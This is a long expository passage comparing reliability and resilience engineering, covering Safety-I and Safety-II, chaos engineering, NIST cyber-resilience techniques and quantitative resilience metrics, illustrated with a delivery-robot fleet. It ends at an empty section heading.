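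### Learning from days when nothing goes wrong

Hollnagel also distinguishes two approaches to safety. In Safety-I, people look for the causes of incidents and accidents and fix them, much as reliability engineers do with FRACAS. In Safety-II, they study everyday work. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles*, a 2022 study of the Swedish unit, describes the aim as understanding how people adapt to difficult conditions so that things usually go right, and then supporting them. Researchers often compare "work as imagined", as described in procedures, with "work as done". Back and colleagues, for example, compared escalation policies with what staff actually did.

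One argument for Safety-II is that successes are far more common than failures, so they offer more to learn from. Another is that Safety-I has stopped producing improvements. *Learning does not just happen*, a 2023 paper on resilience in health care, reports that between 5 and 10% of hospital patients suffer adverse events despite two decades of safety work. This is fairly weak evidence against Safety-I, because hospitals may now treat sicker patients or record harm more thoroughly, and nobody knows what the rate would have been without Safety-I.

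Studying only successes can also mislead. Suppose staff skip a check on 200 of 1,000 shifts, and harm occurs on 2 of those shifts and on 1 of the other 800. Harm is then eight times as common when staff skip the check, but an analyst needs both the successes and the failures to see this. Looking only at the 198 shifts that ended without harm despite the skipped check would make the shortcut seem like a sensible adaptation. Hollnagel himself recommends learning from both successes and failures, according to Birkeli and colleagues.

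### Designing machines that can adapt

Yu and colleagues argue that the resilience of infrastructure comes mainly from the people who run it, because pipes and power lines can't adapt by themselves. Systems engineers still try to design some resilience into the equipment. Azad Madni and Scott Jackson offer rules of thumb for this in *Towards a Conceptual Framework for Resilience Engineering* (2009). One is functional redundancy, which means doing the same job in different ways. For example, a robot might work out its position from both satellites and the turning of its wheels. Others are that performance should decline gradually instead of collapsing, that a person should be able to take over, and that someone should notice and correct a slow drift towards unsafe operation.

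*Exploring System Resiliency and Supporting Design Methods* (2020) draws on later work by Madni, who treats robustness as dependability despite external faults. In this account, resilience requires some change in the system's structure, such as when a fleet transfers its parcels to vans and puts its operators in charge of the stranded robots.

Attackers are harder to plan for than floods, because they look for whatever the designers missed and change tactics when a defence works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals with them in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, volume 2 of its Special Publication 800-160, which it revised in 2021. NIST advises designers to assume that a capable attacker will get in. It sets four goals for a system under attack, which are to anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt, and lists 14 techniques for reaching them. They include:

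- segmentation, which divides a system into separate parts so that an attacker who controls one robot can't easily reach the rest of the fleet;
- diversity, which uses different software or hardware so that one weakness does not expose everything;
- non-persistence, which keeps software and connections running only as long as necessary, so that an intruder may lose access at the next restart;
- substantiated integrity, which checks whether anyone has tampered with data or software.

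NIST also lists reconstitution as an objective, which means restoring as much of the service as possible after an attack. Operators need clean backups and a way to check that the restored parts are trustworthy. Restoring a robot from a backup that the attacker has altered also restores the attacker's access.

Segmentation is particularly useful against unforeseen events because it limits how far damage spreads, whatever the cause. Diversity is less dependable. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, so different programs may also share security weaknesses.

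### Breaking software on purpose

Woods describes companies that run large web services as a natural laboratory for resilience. They change their systems constantly, and even the best of them often have outages or near-outages. Some deliberately cause small failures, a practice known as fault injection or chaos engineering. The best-known tool is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond.

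In a typical exercise, engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as deliveries per hour. They predict that it will hold steady during a particular fault, cause that fault in a small part of the system, and stop if the damage spreads. The delivery company might disconnect 2% of its robots from the map server and predict that they will keep working from stored maps. If the robots stop on the pavement instead, the company has found a brittle dependency while only a few robots are affected.

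An exercise like this tests robustness against a fault that someone anticipated, but it can also build more general skills. According to Woods, small failures show which skills and tools help people to recognise anomalies, coordinate, stop a failure from spreading and decide which functions to protect. Similarly, NASA's mission controllers practised handling anomalies even though they expected the next real one to be different.

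After an incident, many of these companies hold a blameless post-mortem, a review in which staff explain what they saw and did without fear of punishment. They do this because people who expect blame may keep quiet. Birkeli and colleagues write that hospital staff often fail to report incidents, partly because of a culture of shame and blame. Woods also wants organisations to review surprises that staff handled well, because these reveal how people kept a problem from growing. Organisations rarely review such cases because nobody was harmed.

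Companies also keep reserve capacity, which may be idle equipment or engineers on call. Suppose three data centres share the traffic equally and each runs at 60% of its capacity. If one fails, the other two rise to 90% and the service continues. If each had been running at 70%, the remaining two would need 105% of their capacity, and both might become overloaded. The company pays for the idle equipment every day but may need it only once a year, so it is an obvious place to cut costs.

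### Do these practices improve outcomes?

Most of the evidence comes from case studies. These are good at showing how adaptation works, as when Back and colleagues saw a board round free up a third of the patients, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a practice helps. Researchers usually know how an incident ended before they analyse it, so they may be inclined to find resilience in the successes and brittleness in the failures. The accidents that good adaptation prevented are also difficult to count.

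Birkeli and colleagues looked for more systematic evidence on Safety-II tools in health care. From 5,298 records, they found 22 articles describing 16 tools, five of which nobody had evaluated empirically. Most of the studies were descriptive and relied on surveys or interviews with staff, and few measured patient outcomes. The review covers only health care up to February 2023, so it does not show how well fault injection and post-mortems work in software.

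The most studied tool is Learning from Excellence, in which staff report colleagues' good work much as they would report an incident. In a French children's hospital, 88% of staff who answered a survey agreed that it had reduced stress in emergencies, but none of the measured changes was statistically significant. A British children's intensive care unit used the reports to praise good prescribing, and its use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5%. This result is more objective, but it is hard to attribute to the reports without knowing what happened in similar units that did not use them. At the Swedish neonatal unit, most comparisons found no difference in safety culture before and after the daily meetings began, although the low response to the survey could have biased the result.

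A randomised trial in Sweden should provide better evidence. In *Effectiveness- and cost effectiveness of a structured method*, Lohela-Karlsson, Ersson and colleagues (2025) plan to test short team discussions at the end of hospital shifts. For about ten minutes, staff discuss what went well and badly, rate the shift green, yellow or red for both staff and patient safety, and note what they learned. Managers review the results at least once a month. At least 12 hospital units will take part, all starting as controls. At least four adopt the method at each of three steps, four months apart, so the researchers can compare units that have started with those still waiting. The main outcomes are sick leave and quality of care, and the researchers scheduled the evaluation for July 2024 to April 2026.

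Even a clear improvement in this trial would not show that Safety-II works better than Safety-I, because the discussions cover both successes and failures and come with training and regular feedback from managers. To separate the effects, researchers would have to compare units that discuss only failures with units that discuss both, with the same training and feedback in both groups.

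## Does one discipline contain the other, or do they divide the work?

Reliability engineers fit the delivery robot with a spare camera. Madni and Jackson recommend a second way of finding its position, as a rule of thumb for resilience. Both measures are redundancy, so we can't find the boundary between the disciplines by listing their methods. Researchers disagree about whether the two divide the work, whether one includes the other, and whether resilience engineering is a separate discipline.

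A failed position sensor makes a useful test case. The robot finds its position with a satellite receiver, which stops working one morning when damp gets into it. The software detects the failure and switches to estimating position from the turns of the wheels, a method that becomes less accurate with distance. The software limits this to 400 metres, after which the robot stops and alerts an operator, who drives it back to the depot by remote control. A technician replaces the receiver that evening.

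### Before and after deployment

The simplest account divides the work at deployment. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) assigns reliability engineering to the period before an AI system is deployed, when developers try to prevent failures, and resilience engineering to the period after, when the system has to withstand failures and recover from them. For computing infrastructure, developers plan capacity and run load tests before deployment, and operators deal with server downtime and scaling afterwards. For data, the work before deployment is checking integrity, and the work afterwards is dealing with drift.

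Design changes usually become more expensive as a project advances, so it makes sense to look for failures early. Mishra and colleagues expect that good early work will ideally leave little need for repairs in the field.

Redundancy doesn't fit this division. Engineers install the wheel counter before launch, which would make it reliability work, but it is useful only once the receiver fails in the street, which would make it resilience work. Mishra and colleagues mention a similar case. Developers can build watermarks into a generative model before release, a reliability measure that improves resilience by letting people identify the model's output later. Training a second remote operator doesn't fit either, because it is resilience work that the company should preferably do before launch.

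Deployment also happens more than once. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, because developers keep releasing versions meant to outperform the old ones. Developers use what operators learn from one version's failures to improve the next. If the robot's software changes every two weeks, every working day is both after one deployment and before another.

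Paglioni and colleagues instead divide the two disciplines at the point of failure. They say reliability mainly concerns whether a system will avoid disruption, and resilience mainly concerns how it behaves once disruption has begun. This avoids the problem of repeated deployments, but the dividing line depends on what counts as a failure. When the robot switches to its wheel counter, its receiver has failed but the delivery service has not. An engineer responsible for position sensing would say the system recovered from a failure, while one responsible for deliveries would say it avoided one.

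### Resilience as the larger idea

Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, treat reliable performance as part of the broader concept of resilience. They work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and their example is a ship with nobody aboard, such as Sea Hunter, an American vessel launched in 2016. They list three resilience strategies and a way to measure each:

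- prevention, by how much less often disturbances turn into disruptions;
- response, by how much capability the ship keeps at its lowest point;
- recovery, by how much capability it regains and how quickly.

Most conventional reliability work would fall under prevention. Gorman and Payne note that redundancy suits traditional risk analysis and is also easy to understand as a resilience strategy.

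Their argument for the larger concept starts from the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control. An open-loop system follows a set procedure from its starting conditions and can't react to a disturbance. A garden sprinkler on a timer, for example, runs for twenty minutes even in the rain. A fault tree describes such a system well, because the system succeeds if its parts work and conditions stay within the expected range. A closed-loop system observes the results of its actions and corrects them, as an autopilot does when wind pushes a ship off course. Its reliability depends on whether it can return to an acceptable state and how long that takes, so an analyst has to model its behaviour over time. On a crewed ship, people can notice unexpected conditions and work around them, but a ship without a crew has to do this itself.

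According to Gorman and Payne, a standard fault tree doesn't properly account for the mechanisms that contain a fault and restore the ship's functions. It also treats the probability and severity of a failure as separate, although the ship's response can affect both. Suppose a ship loses satellite positioning and its estimated position drifts by up to 1 km an hour. Restoring the signal takes an hour on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. In a channel with 1 km of clear water on either side, the ship could be aground after an hour, and the chance that it still has no signal by then is e⁻¹, or 37%. If the nearest hazard is 10 km away, the ship has ten hours, and the chance falls to e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

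A single branch labelled "positioning lost" can't describe both situations. An analyst could draw a separate tree for each, but the number of trees would grow quickly as the analyst accounted for ice, traffic, fog and faults that persist because nobody is aboard to repair them.

This is a good argument against relying on static fault trees, but it doesn't show that reliability engineering is too narrow, because reliability and risk analysts developed two of the alternatives that Gorman and Payne discuss. One is the dynamic fault tree, in which probabilities change over time and events can have deadlines. The other is dynamic probabilistic risk analysis, which nuclear engineers were among the first to use for whole commercial systems. The article also presents a concept for autonomous ships and doesn't compare the methods in a trial on a real one.

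Paglioni and colleagues, who work on infrastructure at Colorado State University, also treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for resilience. They divide resilience into a proactive part (planning for and anticipating disturbances) and a reactive part (absorbing them, recovering and adapting). Reliability belongs to the proactive part because avoiding a disturbance is one aspect of anticipating it. They consider reliability an adequate basis for decisions about fairly simple or isolated systems, but recommend resilience for tightly connected infrastructure, where they regard failures as inevitable.

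Although they define reliability as one part of resilience, they also use it to measure the rest. They express a system's recovery partly as the reliability it has regained, which may be lower than before the failure, the same, or even higher than when the system was new. They also call resilience "meta-reliability", meaning the reliability of a system's capacity to recover.

### Recovery as part of reliability

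Pan and colleagues treat recoverability as one of six dimensions of AI reliability. It concerns whether failures can be detected, stopped, reversed or contained. Engineers can measure it by the mean time to detect a failure, the mean time to restore service, and how often attempts to return to an earlier state succeed. The other five dimensions are consistency, robustness, predictability, safety and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions).

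Researchers who study organisations took a similar view before resilience engineering existed. They attribute five characteristics to high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents, and one of the five is a commitment to resilience (Haavik, 2021, *Debates and politics in safety science*).

An advantage of this account is that claims about recovery have to meet the same standard as other reliability claims. A manufacturer that calls its robot resilient would have to show, for example, that an operator takes control of 95% of lost robots within five minutes under stated conditions. But if those conditions leave out deliberate jamming of satellite signals, the manufacturer can't use the 95% figure to predict what will happen when someone jams them.

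Laprie's 2008 definition, which Dacier adopts, treats resilience as dependability that persists through change. Laprie meant changes in a system's functions, technology or environment. A damp receiver is an ordinary fault, which a system can tolerate in the usual way by using a wheel counter.

Resilience becomes relevant if the company later fits wheels that are 10% larger and nobody adjusts the counter. The robot will have travelled 440 metres when the counter shows 400. No part is broken, but the backup can no longer be trusted. The test in *How Resilient is your computer system?* fits this case, because it counts a system as resilient if its dependability mechanisms remain appropriate despite changes. The test is particularly useful for software that developers update often, because it gives them a reason to retest the backups as well as the main function. It is less helpful when no existing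 mechanism covers an event and an operator has to improvise.

### Good records and brittle systems

Woods treats reliability and resilience as different and sometimes in tension. He told Increment that reliability is "a record from the past", and that relying on it assumes the future will be just like the past. He contrasts "brittle reliability" with graceful extensibility.

This is too narrow as a definition of reliability. The reliability function R(t) is a probability about the future, and engineers can estimate it for a machine that has never run. Woods is more accurate about the evidence, since the failure rates used in the estimate usually come from past tests or use, under conditions that may change.

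Two companies might each strand one robot in every 10,000 trips. The first has operators who regularly practise steering robots by hand, while the second stopped this training because its good record meant it rarely needed them. Their reliability figures may stay identical for years, until somebody jams satellite signals across the town. Woods argues more generally that pursuing efficiency unintentionally undermines the sources of resilience. He told Increment that organisations have to balance short-run performance against investment in extensibility, because they need both.

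### Is resilience engineering new, and is it fair to safety engineers?

Haavik reports the criticism that resilience engineering repeats research on high-reliability organisations, which had already examined why hazardous work usually goes right. Resilience engineers have offered few factual arguments against this criticism, although Haavik does not take a side. One difference is that resilience engineers tend to treat resilience as a general capacity, while researchers on high-reliability organisations want to separate it into types, such as restoration and recovery.

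Even if the charge is correct, it doesn't make resilience engineering a branch of reliability engineering. Despite the name, research on high-reliability organisations is mostly about how people organise dangerous work and has little to do with calculating failure probabilities.

Nancy Leveson, who published the field's founding book with Woods and Hollnagel, is a harsher critic. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues that "Safety-I", Hollnagel's name for conventional practice, is a straw man. Hollnagel had written that the usual practice of risk assessment implies that designers can foresee and guard against everything that might go wrong. Leveson replies that anyone who believed this would put the risk at zero and have no reason to assess it, and that in 40 years of safety engineering she had never met an engineer who believed it.

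The methods of reliability engineering support her on this point. Engineers use FMEA, fault tree analysis and demonstration tests to find problems before anyone is hurt. FRACAS, however, starts from failures that have already happened, which fits Hollnagel's description of Safety-I.

Leveson also objects to defining safety as things "going right", because more can go right and more can go wrong at the same time. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a chemical plant that meets its daily production quota while releasing toxic chemicals. Haavik lists a related criticism, that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once somebody defines the boundaries of success.

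These objections apply mainly to Safety-II. Leveson deliberately relied on Hollnagel's two books about it, so her criticism doesn't automatically extend to Woods's theory or to engineers who design recovery into equipment. This distinction is easy to lose, as when Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, treats resilience engineering and Safety-II as two names for the same "New-View" of safety.

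Others want to combine the approaches. Aven (2021), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, argues that the literature on all three numbered approaches pays too little attention to risk, and that risk analysis could help people choose an approach for a particular case. Mentges and colleagues describe a similar debate over infrastructure, where some researchers think resilience management adds nothing to risk management and others consider it compulsory. Mentges and colleagues treat the two as complementary, with risk management reducing specific, foreseeable threats and resilience management improving the ability to deal with disruptions as they emerge.

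The resilience side's best answer to Leveson is that no design is complete. Before Leveson's critique appeared, Provan, Woods and others (2019) argued that organisations should guide how workers adapt instead of relying only on central control. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) compares the two positions. Leveson considers a system dangerous if it depends on people adapting, because its designers have failed to control the hazards. Resilience engineers reply that every system depends on this, since people always have to fill gaps in the design. They add that these adaptations usually make a system safer, but that investigators often notice only the ones that contributed to an accident.

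The two sides are closer than Leveson's tone suggests, and much of their remaining dispute is about priorities. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", but she also values flexibility and adaptability and wants designers to let people handle unexpected events. She complains that Hollnagel criticises conventional practices at length and then recommends keeping them.

Leveson would first try to eliminate a hazard, then make it rarer, and only then provide a way to reverse it before it causes harm. For example, a nurse might connect a feeding tube to the wrong line. The best solution is a feeding tube that doesn't fit other lines, the second best is a procedure that makes the mistake rarer, and the third is a way to detect the mistake and undo it. She thinks the safest designs usually include both prevention and reversal.

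### Which disagreements would change the robot?

In the damp receiver example, the same four actions have different labels under the different accounts. The labels in Leveson's row depend on defining the hazard as a robot crossing a road while its own location is unknown.

| Account | Fitting the wheel counter | Switching to it | Stopping and calling an operator | Replacing the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
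| Mishra and colleagues | Reliability | Resilience | Resilience | Resilience |
| Gorman and Payne | Resilience (prevention) | Resilience (prevention) | Resilience (response) | Resilience (recovery) |
| Pan and colleagues | Reliability | Reliability (recoverability) | Reliability (recoverability) | Reliability (repair) |
| Laprie | Dependability | Dependability | Dependability | Dependability |
| Woods | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness if rehearsed, graceful extensibility if improvised | Rebound |
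| Leveson | Makes the hazard rarer | Makes the hazard rarer | Ends the hazard | Restores service to a robot that is already safe |

Many of these differences are only about words. Two engineers, one following Gorman and Payne and the other Pan and colleagues, could build identical robots with the same backup and recovery-time target. The terms have also changed over the years. ReSIST, a European research network, cites a 1985 book that called a system robust if it kept working beyond its normal domain of operation, which is close to what Woods now calls graceful extensibility. A buyer who asks for a "resilient" fleet should therefore specify whether that means spare parts, trained operators or both.

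Gorman and Payne's argument about time would change the design. A static fault tree includes the chance that the wheel counter fails, but not how long the robot can rely on it. Suppose the counter's error grows by 1 metre for every 100 metres travelled, and the robot must know its position to within 2 metres to cross a road safely. The robot should then stop after 200 metres, not 400, even if every part of the backup works.

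The division by phase could also affect what the company builds, probably for the worse. If managers leave resilience to the operations team after launch, that team may find the robots have no remote-control link. Adding one to a fleet already on the streets would cost much more than including it in the original design.

The dispute between Leveson and the resilience engineers affects what the company pays for first. If it followed Leveson's priorities, it would program the robot never to cross a road without a confirmed position, whether or not an operator answers. If it followed Woods, it would also pay for spare operators and let them depart from the usual procedure. The rule should probably come first, because it works whatever caused the loss of position, even if nobody foresaw the cause. But if jamming stops thirty robots at once, the rule keeps them out of traffic while they block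 the pavements until enough operators are free to move them.

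## How can reliability and resilience be measured together?

The delivery company can spend its money on parts that fail less often or on people who get robots moving again sooner. To compare the two, it needs a measure that responds to both. The simplest is availability, which engineers calculate as

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR),

where MTBF counts only operating time. A robot that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to restore has an availability of 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. Sturdier parts that double the MTBF raise this to 2,000/2,010, or 99.5%. A second technician who halves the MTTR raises it to 1,000/1,005, which is the same figure. Availability depends only on the ratio of the two times, so it gives the company no reason to prefer either purchase.

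Over a year of continuous service, a robot would be out of action for about 44 hours with either sturdier parts or a second technician, but customers may prefer one improvement to the other. With sturdier parts, the robot would fail four or five times for 10 hours each, compared with eight or nine times for 5 hours each with a second technician. Fewer failures are better if each one leaves the robot blocking a crossing, while shorter failures are better if it carries medicine that has to arrive within six hours.

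The averages also hide how much the failures vary. An MTTR of 10 hours could come from ten repairs of 10 hours, or from nine of 1 hour and one of 91. Future availability also depends on the robot's condition after a repair. Paglioni and colleagues describe two common assumptions, a perfect repair that makes a machine as good as new and a minimal repair that leaves it as worn as it was just before the failure. If an ageing robot gets only minimal repairs, its failures come closer together, and its availability next year will be lower than last year's.

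### Drawing the disruption as a curve

Availability treats a robot as either working or not, but a fleet can lose part of its capability. Infrastructure engineers measure partial loss with a curve that plots performance over time. The curve is level until a disturbance, then drops, and it may keep falling as one failure causes others. It stays near its low point while people work out what to do, then climbs as they restore the service. It may level off below where it started, or above if they rebuild to a higher standard. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviews 273 publications on such curves and traces the first to a 2003 paper by Michel Bruneau and colleagues.

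Bruneau and colleagues wanted to measure what a community loses in an earthquake. If Q(t) is the quality of its infrastructure at time t, as a percentage of normal, the loss is the area between the curve and the 100% line:

loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, taken from the disruption to full recovery.

Suppose the curve shows the capacity of the radio link through which operators steer the robots. In one event, capacity falls at once to 60% and engineers restore it at a steady rate over 10 hours. The lost area is a triangle of ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 percentage-point-hours, equivalent to two hours with no link. In another event, capacity falls to 20% and engineers restore it over 2 hours. The loss is ½ × 80 × 2 = 80 percentage-point-hours, equivalent to 48 minutes with no link.

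Measured by area, the second event is less than half as bad. But suppose operators need at least 30% of the link's capacity to move robots out of an ambulance's way. The link stays well above that limit in the first event but falls below it for 15 minutes in the second.

An area in percentage-point-hours is also hard for decision-makers to interpret, a criticism reported in *A review of definitions and measures of system resilience* (Hosseini, Barker and Ramirez-Marquez, 2015). Christopher Zobel turned the area into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing the loss by the most a system could lose over some longer period, then subtracting the result from 1. Over 24 hours, the first event scores 0.917 and the second 0.967. Over 100 hours, they score 0.980 and 0.992, so a company can improve its score just by choosing a longer period.

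Henry and Ramirez-Marquez (2010), in *A Generic Quantitative Approach to Resilience*, instead divide what a system regains by what it lost:

resilience = (recovered level − lowest level) / (original level − lowest level).

A system that falls from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90 has regained 30 of the 40 points it lost, so it scores 75%. One that falls only to 80 and climbs back to 90 scores 50%, although it lost less and ended at the same level. Every full recovery scores 100%, however deep the fall. A system that never falls has no score, because the formula would divide by zero. Henry and Ramirez-Marquez accept this, since they would call such a system robust or reliable.

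Their 2012 paper, *Generic metrics and quantitative approaches for system resilience*, lets the ratio change with time, which makes it more useful for comparing how fast systems recover. The measures give different impressions of the two radio failures:

| Measure | Fall to 60%, restored over 10 hours | Fall to 20%, restored over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Area lost (percentage-point-hours) | 200 | 80 |
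| Zobel's score over 24 hours | 0.917 | 0.967 |
| Recovery ratio after 2 hours | 20% | 100% |
| Recovery ratio after 10 hours | 100% | 100% |
| Time below the 30% limit | None | 15 minutes |

Only the last row favours the first event. The choice of metric affects real decisions. Poulin and Kane found only one publication that directly compared such metrics, a study of a traffic system in which an area measure and a threshold measure led to different recommendations.

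### Setting limits on loss and time

Stephanie Chang and Masanobu Shinozuka built the limits into the measure. In their approach, resilience is the probability that the initial loss stays below a maximum r* and the recovery time below a maximum t*, for a disruption of a given size:

resilience = P(loss < r* and recovery time < t*).

The delivery company might set the limits for its radio link at 70 percentage points and 12 hours. The link stays within both limits in the first event but not in the second. If the company simulates 1,000 floods of a certain depth and the link stays within both limits in 920 of them, its resilience to such floods is 0.92.

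This is probably the easiest curve measure to use alongside reliability, because both are probabilities of meeting a stated requirement under stated conditions. Its weakness, as Hosseini and colleagues point out, is that missing both limits counts the same as missing one. It also treats a link that misses the time limit by a minute the same as one that stays down for a month.

A limit can also help to show adaptation. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) plots the performance of a hypothetical system through two damaging events. Performance falls below a failure threshold in the first event, but the system then improves, and its performance stays above the threshold in the second. With real events, an analyst would also have to check that the second was as severe as the first.

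### Adding restoration to reliability

The curve measures start once something has gone wrong, so they say nothing about how often that happens. Youn, Hu and Wang (2011), in *Resilience-Driven System Design of Complex Engineered Systems*, combine the two by defining resilience as reliability plus restoration:

resilience = R + ρ(1 − R).

R is the reliability, and ρ is the chance of successful restoration when the system would otherwise fail. (Youn and colleagues use the symbol ρ for the whole second term, but the result is the same.)

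Youn, Hu and colleagues (2011), in *Resilience Allocation for Resilient Engineered System Design*, break restoration into three steps. Suppose a bearing in a robot's motor starts to wear. The software has to recognise the fault, which it does 90% of the time. It then has to predict correctly how long the motor will last, which it does in 90% of the cases it has recognised. Finally, a technician has to replace the bearing in time, which happens in 80% of the cases with a correct prediction. Each figure is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying them doesn't require the steps to be independent:

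ρ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648.

If the robot has a 95% chance of completing a month without a failure when nobody intervenes, then

resilience = 0.95 + 0.648 × 0.05 ≈ 0.982.

Out of 1,000 robots, 50 would have failed during the month, but the company saves about 32 of them and 18 still fail.

In this example, the technician acts before the motor seizes, so the customer never sees a failure. An engineer who counts the technician as part of the system could reasonably call 0.982 the system's reliability. The formula therefore measures predictive maintenance better than it measures how a company copes with a flood it didn't foresee.

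### Prevention or restoration?

The share of robots that still fail is (1 − R)(1 − ρ), here 0.05 × 0.352 = 0.0176. Halving either factor halves the result, just as doubling MTBF and halving MTTR had the same effect on availability, so the choice of which factor to reduce depends on what each improvement costs. Restoration adds more to an unreliable machine than to a reliable one. With ρ at 0.648, it adds 13 percentage points if R is 0.80 but only about 0.6 if R is 0.99.

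Suppose the company can afford one of two programmes at the same price. Better bearings would raise R from 0.95 to 0.97. More technicians would raise the chance of a timely replacement from 80% to 95%, which would raise ρ to about 0.77. Each month, 10.6 robots in 1,000 would still fail with the better bearings, compared with 11.5 with more technicians, so the bearings look slightly better.

That calculation assumes that ρ stays constant as R rises, but it may not. Of the 50 potential failures, suppose 40 are worn bearings, which the company catches 75% of the time, and 10 are unusual faults, which it catches 24% of the time. The average is still 64.8%. If the better bearings prevent 20 of the bearing failures, unusual faults make up a larger share of the rest, and ρ falls to 58%. Then 12.6 in 1,000 robots still fail, and the technicians become the better purchase. Youn and colleagues hold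 the success rate of repairs constant in their calculations, though they note that it could vary with reliability.

They applied the formula to a simplified design for an aircraft control actuator, which moves surfaces such as the rudder. It has four subsystems, and all four have to work. For a target of 0.95, they compared the cheapest design that relied on redundancy alone with the cheapest that could also predict failures:

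| | Redundancy alone | Redundancy and failure prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 11 | 8 |
| Life-cycle cost (in the model's units) | 82.3 | 45.9 |

The 44% saving comes from a model and depends on assumed costs, including that a repair costs three times as much after a failure as before one. The model also assumes that all components and prediction units fail independently. If the prediction units share software that misreads the same kind of fault, the eight-component design could be much less dependable than calculated. The comparison is good evidence that failure prediction can replace some spares, but weak evidence of how much money this would save.

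Hosseini and colleagues raise two more problems with the formula. It leaves out restoration time, so a robot that returns to service after five minutes counts the same as one that returns after five weeks. The conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate for a disruption that has never happened. *Decision Making under Uncertainty for Design of Resilient Engineered Systems* (2019) proposes a broader method for modelling resilience over time and choosing a mix of redundancy, robustness and restoration to maximise the system's value to the firm.

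### A measure that includes recovery time

Paglioni and colleagues, who treat recovery as an extension of repair, also include time. Their measure of reactive resilience is

ρᵣ = (1 − q) × (1 − recovery time / mission time left when the failure occurs),

where q is the gap between the reliability of a new system, which they set at 1, and its reliability after recovery. Suppose a robot fails 600 hours into a 1,000-hour mission, takes 40 hours to restore, and returns with a reliability of 0.9. Its score is

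0.9 × (1 − 40/400) = 0.81.

An instant recovery to as-new condition scores 1, and a recovery that takes longer than the rest of the mission scores 0.

The proposal adds the quality of the recovery, while the formula of Youn and colleagues leaves out both its quality and its duration. But the proposal doesn't include the chance that the system fails or that the recovery works, so it can't replace their formula. Its score also depends heavily on when the failure occurs. If the same robot fails at 900 hours and the workshop does the same job, the score falls to 0.54. This makes sense for a single mission with a fixed end, but it would be a poor way to compare two workshops.

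The scale is also flawed because Paglioni and colleagues allow q to be negative when a recovery leaves the system better than new. By their definition, a negative q would require a reliability above 1, which is impossible for a probability. They present the formula as a first step that covers only the response to failure and still needs validation.

### What the numbers leave out

Every curve depends on what its vertical axis measures. Poulin and Kane distinguish measures of availability, productivity and quality. If 60 of the company's 100 robots work after a flood, the fleet's availability is 60%. If the flood has also closed shops and cut orders by 40%, those robots can meet all the remaining demand, so the fleet's productivity relative to demand is 100%. Each parcel might still arrive an hour late, which only a quality measure would show.

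The choice of baseline matters just as much. Three years after Hurricane Katrina, some areas had only half as many electricity customers as before. A utility that had reconnected everyone who remained would score 50% against the customer count before the storm and 100% against the new count. A system can also recover well even if its normal performance is poor. Poulin and Kane cite a comparison in which Los Angeles had worse everyday traffic delays than Jacksonville but was more resilient when disrupted.

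Henry and Ramirez-Marquez give a more troubling example, although they present it as a success. The financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald had its offices at the top of the World Trade Center's North Tower, and the attack of September 11, 2001 killed every employee who was at work there. Less than two months later, the firm was handling its usual volume of bond trading and 80% of its usual stock trading. Because it eventually recovered fully, they give it a resilience of 100%. That is accurate for trading volume, but a measure of trading volume cannot include the deaths.

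Recorded averages can be misleading when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare events account for much of the total. Suppose a fleet loses 1 hour of service in 99 of every 100 disruptions and 1,000 hours in the other. The long-run average is about 11 hours per disruption. But there is a 61% chance that a company with 50 disruptions on record has never had a large one, and its recorded average would then be 1 hour. For some heavy-tailed distributions the true average is infinite, so the recorded average never settles on a value, no matter how long the record is.

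Averaging whole curves can hide a dangerous event even when the record is complete. Suppose half of all outages cut the radio link completely for the first hour after a storm and the other half for the second hour. The average curve shows 50% capacity for two hours and never falls below the 30% limit, although capacity does in every outage. For this kind of reason, Poulin and Kane warn against condensing many curves into one "expected" curve. The company would learn more from the share of outages that fell below the limit and from the worst few curves.

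The hardest problem is that a curve describes the response to only one event. Cantor Fitzgerald had copies of its computer systems in New Jersey and London, which would have helped after many kinds of disaster. But Henry and Ramirez-Marquez also attribute its recovery to the chief executive, who survived because he was late for work that day. The curve reflects both the preparation and the luck, and nobody could separate them by studying its shape. Simulated curves, which are far more common than real ones, avoid this kind of luck but include only the events the modellers thought of.

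### Counting spare capacity

Another approach is to measure what a system has available before anything happens. Gorman and Payne list five resources that an autonomous ship needs to keep or regain control. For the delivery fleet, each suggests something to count:

- time: how far a robot can travel safely after it loses its position;
- knowledge: how quickly an operator can find out where a robot is and why it stopped;
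- readiness: how many staff have steered a robot by hand in the past month;
- material: how many robots and vans are idle on a normal day;
- energy: how much charge the batteries have left at the end of a shift.

Gorman and Payne treat the available time as determining whether the other resources are sufficient. For example, ten spare vans are of little use if the parcels spoil in an hour and the vans take two hours to arrive.

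These indicators can reveal a problem while performance is still normal. For example, the remote operator can free six robots an hour. If routine calls account for four, the operator can free two more an hour in an emergency, so clearing 30 stranded robots takes 15 hours. If the fleet grows until routine calls account for five, clearing the same 30 takes 30 hours. The company has then lost half its reserve, even though on ordinary days every parcel still arrives on time and availability doesn't change.

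Spare operator time is useful whether a flood, a jammed satellite signal or a faulty software update strands the robots, so the company doesn't have to predict which will happen. It can also count most of these resources directly, whereas Hollnagel's grid relies on staff ratings. But a count can overstate the reserve, as it would have with the borrowed nurses at St Thomas' who couldn't give intravenous infusions. The company could check its figures with unannounced drills, for example by timing how long a second operator takes to start freeing robots. Even then, it wouldn't know how much reserve an unforeseen event will require.

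## When does improving one make the other worse?

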